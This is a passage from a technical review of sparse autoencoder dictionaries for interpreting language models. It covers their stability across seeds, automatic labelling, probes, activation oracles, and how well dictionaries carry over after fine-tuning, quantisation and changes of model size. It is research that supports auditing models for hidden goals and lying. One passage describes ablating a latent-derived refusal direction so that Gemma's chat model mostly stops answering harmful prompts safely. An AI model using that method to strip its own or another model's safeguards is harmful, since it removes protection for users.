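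Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were generally more stable in deeper layers, though some Pythia models didn't follow this pattern. An earlier study had matched latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this.

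### Splitting, absorption and labels

Feature splitting, a known fault of SAEs, makes it risky to copy labels between dictionaries. A broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a base64 latent, found by Bricken and colleagues, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Someone who copies the label "base64" to the most similar latent in another dictionary may attach it to one that responds only to digits.

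In feature absorption, a broad latent stops responding to some of its cases because a narrower latent has taken them over. The "starts with S" latent that ignores the word "short" is an example. Paulo and Belrose cite a similar case from Chanin and colleagues (2024), with a latent for "starts with L" and another for the token "lion". To see why this happens, let s be the direction for "starts with L" and a the direction for everything else the model represents about "lion". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation on "lion" is s + a. An SAE with a sparsity penalty on the sum of its latents' values can reconstruct this in two ways:

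separate latents for s and a: values 1 and 1, penalty proportional to 2

one "lion" latent along (s + a)/√2: value √2, penalty proportional to about 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, but using the single latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty or, in a TopK SAE, frees one of the k places for another latent. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with L" latent does not activate on "lion", even though the model represents the word's first letter.

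The exceptions depend on which narrow latents a dictionary happened to learn, and labels seldom include them. This is a particular problem in an audit, where people are tempted to treat an inactive latent as evidence that something is absent. Suppose a latent labelled "false statement" never activates on false medical statements because a narrower latent activates instead. An analyst who knows the dictionary well would check both latents. Someone who copies the label to another model's dictionary will not know which exceptions apply there.

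Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data didn't systematically reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often did better than the 500-million-token reference. But absorption probably isn't the main reason that dictionaries trained from different seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption but makes the dictionaries more similar.

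Labels seem to carry over when the directions match closely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and generated a label for each latent. A language model then rated how similar the paired labels were, from 1 to 10, for 20 pairs from each range of cosines. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up about 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3. Those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those in the lowest range averaged 1.7. This is encouraging for copying labels between two dictionaries of one model, although two similar labels could both miss the same kind of exception.

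### Different latents, same space

Another reply is that dictionaries from different training runs can differ in their individual latents and still cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, those that don't reliably reappear across runs, together spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

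They also found that disabling four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatic labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable latents and 11% of the time for stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. So the stable part of a dictionary seems to reflect something the model has learned.

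This reply is convincing for reconstruction, because a linear map between models only has to map the space as a whole. It is much weaker for labels, which belong to individual latents. Average prediction loss is also a poor guide to rare features, which may be what an auditor is looking for. In Song and colleagues' data, the matched latents that fired most often had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, while the rarest averaged 0.51.

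### Making dictionaries more consistent

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard test of a dictionary, partly so that they can reuse labels. Their score is the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries' decoder directions:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here dᵢ is a latent's direction in one dictionary, d′ᵢ is its partner's direction in the other, and n is the number of latents. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scaling of their latents.

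They have a theoretical reason for optimism. If each activation combines at most k features, and no two such combinations give the same activation, then suitable data determine the features uniquely, again apart from order and scaling. On artificial data with 16 features and 16 latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 at recovering the true features, and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. With 160 latents for 80 features, a dictionary still matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Spare latents can duplicate the true features in different ways, so two dictionaries may disagree even when both are nearly right. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so researchers can't match the number of latents to it.

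Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80, using the settings that gave the most agreement. This doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, report the opposite. This may be because the average includes latents that hardly ever fire, and Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary had more of these. For now, it's hard to recommend either design for consistency alone.

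Researchers can also select the consistent latents after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method requires several training runs, but Lim and colleagues found that six simple statistics from a single run predict which latents are stable. The best of the six was how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

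The predictor also worked on other models. After training on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, it scored 82% on a 410-million-parameter Pythia and 77% on GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 result required rescaling the statistics for that model. Without rescaling, the score was 41%, worse than guessing. A non-specialist could easily miss a step like that.

### Matching afterwards or training together

This evidence counts most against training a dictionary for each model separately and then matching the latents. If two dictionaries for one model share only 42% of their latents, a similar figure for two different models is almost no evidence of how the models differ. The seed experiments show that SAEs alone can produce many mismatches like those that Lan and colleagues found. Any such comparison needs a control in which the same method matches two dictionaries of a single model.

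The case is weaker against methods that use only one dictionary. Chen and colleagues map an existing dictionary to a new model, so it does not have to match a second dictionary trained independently. Training one dictionary jointly on several models also avoids the matching problem, because all the models share the same latents. Another joint run would still produce a somewhat different dictionary, with its own splits and absorbed cases, so anyone who retrained it would have to check the labels again.

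## The case for rebuilding the tools for every model, or using tools that need no dictionary

Some researchers think transfer isn't worth the trouble. If someone has to check the labels each time a dictionary is transferred to a new model, it may be simpler to train a new dictionary on that model and have a language model write new labels. Others would use no dictionary, and would instead train a language model to describe activations in plain words or fit a small classifier for the one concept they care about.

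### Dictionaries for whole model families

Most people can afford to rebuild the tools only if someone else pays for the training and publishes the result. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models because the cost of a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. They trained SAEs at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has over 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total. Training them used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes).

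Similar suites followed for other families. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. In the table, the three sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

| Suite | Models | Coverage | Latents per dictionary |
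|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | Three sites at every layer of 2B and 9B; residual stream at three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Three sites and transcoders at every layer | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | Three sites and transcoders at every layer | 16K and 262K; up to 1M at four layers |
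| Qwen-Scope | Seven models, from 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32K to 128K |

Qwen-Scope has 544 SAEs with about 37 million latents in total, calculated from the layers and widths for each model. The Qwen Team doesn't state the training cost. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters for Gemma Scope 2.

A single dictionary is much less daunting. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips can process one batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds. With 4,096 activations in a batch and 8 billion in the whole training run, this comes to

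(8,000,000,000 / 4,096) × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

or about a day. One such SAE for every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B would make 42 × 3 = 126 SAEs. At the same speed, they would keep the eight chips busy for about four months, on top of the cost of running Gemma to collect the activations. So someone who already knows which layer to study can get a dictionary quickly, while someone who doesn't know needs the whole suite.

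Several techniques reduce the work. Activations at different layers can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so the training settings would normally need tuning for each layer. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations to a common average size and then used the same learning rate throughout. They also found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as running Gemma again to regenerate them. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training SAEs for groups of layers rather than for each layer. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own responses.

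Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries retrained from different random seeds for some settings. In those settings, users can check whether a latent they care about reappears.

But a published suite covers only the models its makers chose, and it may arrive late. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after Gemma 3. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries are for base models, except those for Qwen3.5-27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore provides a separate set for the chat versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people use. It also covers attention and MLP outputs, which Qwen-Scope leaves out.

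Using a published dictionary correctly also takes some care, because the right way to prepare the activations depends on the suite. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates 44 released SAEs and shows how the requirements differ. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs require the user to centre and rescale every activation first. The Qwen Team filtered out extremely large or small activations during training but didn't specify the exact threshold, so users can't reproduce the filter exactly. A non-specialist who skips one of these steps will still get numbers from the dictionary and may not notice that they are wrong.

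A dedicated dictionary doesn't capture everything either. In the same evaluation, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16K latents at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B explained 77% of the variance with about 38 latents active per token, and a version with about 76 active explained 81%. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained dedicated SAEs on four models of about a billion parameters each, and these SAEs explained between 81% and 87%. Rebuilding avoids the errors that a map between models would add, but not the SAE's own errors.

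### Letting a language model write the labels

Nobody could label 30 million latents by hand. Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual automatic method when they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs. It has four steps:

1. Run the target model and its SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens in this case) and record where each latent is active.
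2. Show a language model some of those passages, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels.
3. Give only the label to a language model, along with new passages, and ask it to predict how active the latent is on each token. This is called simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

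For example, suppose a latent's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 8 and 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. If the label is too broad and leads to a prediction of 0, 8, 8 and 0, the score drops to 0.58.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. It also traditionally uses only passages on which the latent is active, so it can miss labels that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues propose treating the label as a yes-or-no test instead. In detection, the judge reads a mixture of passages and picks out those that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the latent is active. A label that names the right word but leaves out the context it depends on can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it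 helps to use both.

Their published prices allow a rough estimate for a whole model. With one dictionary of 131,072 latents at every layer and site, Gemma 2 9B has

42 layers × 3 sites × 131,072 latents = 16,515,072 latents to label

The scoring prices below assume that Llama 70B judges 100 passages per latent.

| Task | Price per million latents | Cost for 16.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $200 | $3,300 |
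| Detection | $5,880 | $97,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $112,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $595,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $3.1 million |

For a single dictionary at one layer, writing the labels would cost about $26, and testing them with detection would cost about $770, roughly 30 times as much. Using fewer passages would reduce the scoring costs proportionally, and prices have probably changed since 2024.

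This weakens part of the economic case for sharing dictionaries between models. Sharing avoids the cost of writing new labels, but that is the smallest item in the table, and checking all the old labels on a new model would cost far more. Reuse would save more if people had improved the labels by hand.

Costs had already fallen a lot by the time of these estimates. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

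### How often the labels are wrong

Automatic labels have no single error rate, partly because most are neither completely right nor completely wrong. As an example, Paulo and colleagues labelled latents that are active on an ordinary sentence. One label, for feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 and 0.88 on the two yes-or-no tests. Another, for verb phrases indicating "necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", scored only 0.63 and 0.59. Guessing would score about 0.5 on an even mix of passages that do and don't activate the latent, so the second label is little help in predicting when its latent will activate.

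The automatic scores agree only moderately with people's judgments of a label. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages on which their latents were active. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scoring with text embeddings is far cheaper than all three, at about $500 per million latents, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

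Label scores also depend heavily on how hard the test is. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the judge 14 passages per latent: two from those on which the latent is most active, two from a sample weighted towards high activity, and ten chosen at random. If the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge who ignored the label and always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. Random passages are also easy to rule out, so a label that is too broad can still pass. For example, the label "medicine" for a latent about drug doses will pass easily if the other passages are about football.

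EleutherAI tried a harder test, in which a language model saw only a latent's label and had to write ten new passages that would activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the 300 labels tested, all from a GPT-2 dictionary, the model failed to write text that did so. Some of these failures may have happened because the model wrote poor passages. But they may also mean that the labels leave out context the latent needs, an error that a test with random passages is likely to miss.

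The choice of examples in the second step also affects the labels. Labels based only on a latent's strongest activations tend to be precise but miss many of its weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range covers more cases but sometimes produces a label so broad that it means little. Some latents activate so rarely that they provide hardly any examples. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. With longer passages, like those in the SAE's training, this fell to 5%.

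Other latents are easier to describe by what they make the model do. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma produce words related to reputation, although no simple property of the input explained when it was active. For such cases, they steer the model with the latent and measure how much the resulting text helps a judge predict the label. Latents with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a low score for an ordinary label doesn't mean the latent is useless.

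A high score also doesn't prove that a latent reflects anything the target model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues saw good label scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the same problem in its title. A random network still receives real text, so an SAE can find patterns in that text even if the network does nothing useful with them. For someone examining an unfamiliar model, automatic labels are good enough to suggest which latents to look at, but not to settle what a particular latent does.

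### Descriptions instead of dictionaries

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses text where an SAE uses latents. One language model, V, turns an activation x into a written description. Another model, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

description = V(x)

x̂ = R(description)

Training favours descriptions from which the activation x can be reconstructed with a small error ‖x − x̂‖². The user reads a sentence or two about each activation, so nobody has to label latents or choose a dictionary width. The description can also combine ideas that a dictionary would split between several latents. This method is slower than an SAE because a language model has to write text for each activation, whereas an SAE encodes it with one matrix multiplication.

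The rebuilding step is a useful check, because a description with no information about x would give a poor x̂. But it doesn't guarantee that everything in the description is true. Suppose an activation represents a recipe in French, and the description is "a chef in Lyon is writing down a recipe". If R has learned to rebuild a French recipe from such sentences, the error will be small even though the model being studied represents nothing about chefs or Lyon. The description can also leave things out. If French recipes usually mention butter, R may add the direction for butter even when the description doesn't mention it, so the reader won't learn that the activation contained it.

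In principle, V and R could depend on details of wording that people would read as ordinary style. To test a claim in a description, researchers can delete it, rebuild the activation from the edited text, and put the result into the running model. If removing "in Lyon" changes neither the rebuilt activation nor the model's output, the phrase probably added no information.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The idea grew out of a simpler technique that Paulo and colleagues describe. Researchers ask a model what a placeholder word means and insert the activation or feature direction at that word's position, and the model continues the text as if the placeholder had a meaning. An oracle is also trained on activations paired with questions whose answers the trainers already know. A user can then ask something like "Is the speaker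 hiding a goal?" without choosing any latents.

An oracle is probably the most convenient of these tools for a non-specialist, but it is also easy to misuse. It can answer fluently even when the activation contains no information relevant to the question, and a leading question may get the answer it suggests. Its answers may also come from clues about the prompt that anyone could have read in the text. Good results on training questions don't show how well it will answer kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, and questions about hidden goals are likely to be among them.

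Running the oracle on ordinary models as well gives a basic control. If it reports a hidden goal for 12 of 100 activations from a suspect model and for 11 of 100 from a model known to be harmless, the reports are very weak evidence that the suspect model has a hidden goal.

Tools that need no dictionary also take work for each model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) says that people usually have to rebuild SAEs, probes and tools that describe activations in words for every new model. Like an SAE, an NLA can't read another model's activations directly. Kim and colleagues feed other models' activations into an existing NLA through adapters, but that is a form of transfer.

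The Universal Activation Verbalizer of Zhao and colleagues (2026) addresses the same limitation. A verbalizer is a model that describes activations in words, and Kim and colleagues cite this one as an attempt to extend a verbalizer beyond its original model. If it works well on unseen models, it will support the case for reusable tools more than the case for rebuilding them. To work, it must receive the new model's activations in a form it can process, and its descriptions must be true of the new model. Fluent text is not evidence of either, because a language model can write a plausible description of a badly translated activation.

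| Tool | What a new target model needs | What the user gets | A check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dictionary | An SAE for each layer and site, and labels | Labelled latents | Variance explained, label scores, steering |
| Natural language autoencoder | A new pair of models, or a map into an old one | A written description | Error of the rebuilt activation, editing the text |
| Activation oracle | A newly trained oracle, or a map into an old one | Answers to questions | Questions with known answers, harmless models |
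| Universal Activation Verbalizer | A connection to the existing verbalizer | A written description | Comparison with facts known about the new model |
| Probe | A small classifier for each concept | A score for that concept | Accuracy on new labelled examples |

### Simple probes and the pragmatic argument

The probe in the last row is the simplest of these tools. It is usually a linear classifier that calculates

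p = σ(w · x + c)

where w is a direction in activation space, c is a constant and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for harmful requests, one collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the activations, and fits w and c to tell the two groups apart. An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters. A Qwen-Scope SAE with 65,536 latents for the same layer has about 537 million.

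In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and that it was changing its priorities as a result. The team still published the much larger Gemma Scope 2 that year, though *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". McDougall and colleagues write that they remain interested in using SAEs to study circuits and debug strange behaviour, but are less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE. They add that a full suite still takes a lot of resources compared with probes or steering.

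A probe's advantage at this sort of task isn't very surprising, because it is trained to separate the two groups, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation from a few latents. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for little of the variance, the SAE may lose some of it. Splitting and absorption may also scatter the concept over several latents, whereas the probe can use whatever combination of directions works best.

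The pragmatic argument is also strong for new models, because the labelled texts used to train a probe can be reused even though the probe's weights are specific to one model. Someone with a good collection of harmful and harmless prompts can run it through a new model and fit a new probe, without matching features or mapping one model's activations to another's. Deciding what counts as harmful and collecting examples takes the most effort, and that work doesn't have to be repeated.

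This works less well for properties of the model itself. A prompt that asks for help with a crime can keep the same label for every model, but whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model giving it represents as true. The same text might be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so a probe for lying needs fresh labels for each target, and getting them may require knowledge that the auditor lacks. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If all the harmful prompts in the collection are short, it may partly detect length, and only testing it on different data will reveal this.

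Defenders reply that detecting known concepts was never the main use of dictionaries. Unlike a probe, which needs someone to name a concept and supply examples, a dictionary contains candidate concepts that nobody asked for, so it could reveal a problem the auditor hadn't thought of. I think this is the strongest reason to keep dictionaries for unfamiliar models, because auditors of those models usually don't know what to look for.

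The evidence for rebuilding dictionaries for every model is weaker than the argument for it. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by their activity on the faulty response identified one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese while keeping the English answer. This is a convenient way to debug a model, but anyone reading the response could already see the fault, and a probe for Chinese would have been easy to train.

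*Qwen-Scope* also describes a standard way to find latents for steering, which is to compare their average activity on examples with and without the desired property. This requires the same labelled examples as a probe, so it gives up the advantage that the defenders claim. Searching the latents' labels needs no examples, but the user must think of the right words, and errors in those labels carry over to the results. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open problem to find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines. For discovery, a fair comparison would give investigators a model with a problem they haven't been told about, and let some use a dictionary while others use only probes and conversation.

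## Whether a dictionary survives fine-tuning, compression and a change of size

A dictionary is most likely to work on a new model if that model is closely related to the original. Many of the models people use are related in this way, because companies fine-tune a base model into a chat model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and release it in several sizes. If dictionaries failed even on these models, there would be little reason to expect them to work on unrelated ones.

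### From base model to chat model

Kissane and colleagues (2024) swapped dictionaries between the base and chat models of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model's residual stream, then ran it with the same weights on the other model in the pair. This worked well for Mistral and Qwen. The Mistral chat model predicted text about as well with the base SAE's reconstruction in place as with its own SAE's, although the base SAE used more active latents per token.

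There were two exceptions. Fewer than 1% of activations were far longer than the rest, mostly at newlines and at the token that marks the start of a text. The swapped SAEs reconstructed these so badly that Kissane and colleagues left them out of most measurements. The swap also failed completely on Gemma, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. The Mistral and Qwen results gave no reason to expect this failure.

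A little extra training fixed the problem with the long activations. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. It then performed about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with the long activations included. They didn't check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of web text. To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, they ran first the base model on chat logs, then the chat model on the same kind of text. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% with the change of text and by another 2 to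 3% with the change of model, so most of the loss would have occurred without fine-tuning. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had been trained on a lot of conversation.

### When a label goes stale

Good reconstruction doesn't mean that the latents still respond to the same things. Galichin and colleagues ran each pair of models on identical text and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, they compared the sets of active latents:

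overlap = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either model)

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 of them at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. The base dictionary could still reconstruct the chat model's activations, but with a different selection of latents. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

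Galichin and colleagues then studied how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests, which the base model doesn't do. Earlier work had found that a single direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, controls much of this behaviour. They used the base SAE to find, in each model, the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful instructions. Only five latents were on both lists.

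To test whether the latents mattered, they combined each list into a direction r of length 1 that came as close as possible to the refusal direction. They then removed it from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts:

x becomes x − (r · x) r

Without any intervention, all of the chat model's answers were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list left about 10% of answers safe, while removing the one built from the base model's list left about 70% safe. Adding the direction from the chat model's list made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless prompts, compared with under 5% for the direction from the base model's list.

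So the base dictionary did contain latents that control refusal, but studying the base model would have pointed to the wrong ones. Some of the difference between the lists may come from formatting, though, because the prompts were in chat format for the chat model and plain format for the base model. The experiment also covered only one behaviour in one small model.

Suppose a latent labelled "legal warnings" is active on 1,000 tokens in a large sample, all of them in contracts. After fine-tuning, it is still active on those tokens, and also on 10 tokens in requests for help with a crime. The label is still right for 99% of the tokens that activate the latent, so it would pass an ordinary label test, and variance explained would hardly change. But the label now omits the use an auditor would most want to know about, and searching the labels for "harmful request" wouldn't find the latent.

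Even light fine-tuning can change which latents are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each, and ran Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on it before and after. After training on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average cosine similarity between the original and new activations at layer 22 was 0.96, but the similarity of the latents' values was only 0.56. The change was smaller at layer 7, with similarities of 0.996 and 0.87. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gave 0.98 and 0.71 at layer 22.

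Both numbers in each pair can be right because activations often share a large component that the SAE subtracts before encoding. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the SAE's offset is (10, 0, 0) and it has one latent for each of the other two axes, the latents change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. It therefore isn't safe to reuse labels just because the raw activations look alike. However, Chopra's measure may exaggerate the problem, since a tiny change in an activation can switch a latent on or off if the latent was close to its threshold.

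One remedy is to label the latents again on the fine-tuned model, which takes little compute for a single dictionary. But harmful requests can appear in the new labels only if the sample text includes some, and the web text people normally use for labelling has few such requests in chat format.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends tying each SAE to the exact model version and kind of data on which it was validated. It also advises repeating causal tests whenever the SAE is retrained, which would include a quick repair like the one for Mistral. The tests should match the intended use, because the audit found five cases in which a latent worked for either detecting a feature or steering but failed completely at the other.

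### Pruned and quantised models

Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, while quantisation stores every weight with fewer bits. Neither changes the model's width, so the original dictionary still runs on the compressed model.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested pruning on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They removed half of the attention and MLP weights with a method called Wanda, which scores each weight as

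importance = |weight| × (size of the input that it multiplies)

and removes the lowest-scoring ones. They then compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. They also tried a shortcut, which was to prune the SAE itself. The table shows the variance explained at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma.

| Site | Original SAE | Original SAE with 25% of its weights removed | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
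| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.750 |

In the residual stream, a new SAE is hardly worth training on the pruned model, but for MLP outputs it explains noticeably more than the original. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs could be used to change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without disturbing others. On this test with MLP outputs, the original SAE scored 0.55 and the new one only 0.19. It seems odd that an SAE trained on the pruned model did so much worse, which may mean the new SAEs weren't very good. If so, the comparison makes reusing the original SAEs look better than it is.

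They left quantisation for future work, but Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, has since tested it. The method was round-to-nearest, in which b is the number of bits:

rounded weight = s × round(weight / s), where s = (largest weight in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.7, s is 0.1 with 4 bits, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, s is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes about 0.2315.

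Duan ran the same SAE on the original and quantised models and measured the correlation between each latent's activity in the two. Latents counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5. The last column shows the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the cross-entropy (lower is better).

| Bits | Survived, Pythia-70M | Survived, Gemma 2 2B | Damaged, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity, Gemma 2 2B |
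|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 8 bits, the old labels probably still apply to nearly all of the latents tested. At 6 bits, about half of the latents no longer follow their original pattern closely, but a user who checked only Gemma's performance would miss this because it still predicts text almost as well as before.

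The 4-bit results may be too pessimistic for many real deployments, which use more careful rounding methods. But the test leaves out rare features, because Duan counted only latents active on more than one token in 1,000, which for Gemma meant 7,144 out of 16,384.

Duan also pruned the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, and only 39% of the latents survived. Gupte and colleagues still found good reconstruction after removing half of the weights, but they used a better pruning method and didn't compare each latent's activity before and after. As with fine-tuning, a dictionary may still reconstruct a model's activations well even when many of its latents respond differently than before.

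A tool could at least use each latent's peak activation in the original model to warn users which latents are most at risk before anyone quantises it. When Gemma was quantised to 6 bits, 92% of the latents in the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest.

### From a smaller model to a larger one

When the models differ in width, the dictionary needs a map, and Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed test of one. Their method, model stitching, uses a pair of maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B. One takes B's activation x_B to Mx_B + m in A's space, and the other takes A's activation x_A to Nx_A + n in B's. They fitted the maps on 180,000 passages of web text, leaving out special tokens. For GPT-2, they matched layer 6 of the small model with layer 10 of the medium one. With the offsets included, an activation from B goes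 down to A's space, through A's SAE and back up:

   z = TopK(E(Mx_B + m − b))

   x̂_B = N(Dz + b) + n

One can use the result as it is, or as the starting point for training a new SAE on B.

One way to test the maps without a dictionary is to start processing a text in one model and finish in the other. When GPT-2 medium took over from GPT-2 small halfway, the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The map therefore worked about as well as one could expect, but the larger model couldn't make up for what the smaller one had failed to compute. Gemma did worse. The combination had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2-billion-parameter model alone.

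The next table shows how well the transferred dictionaries worked without further training. "Loss added" is the increase in cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Models | Variance explained, smaller model | Variance explained, larger model | Loss added, smaller model | Loss added, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
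| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

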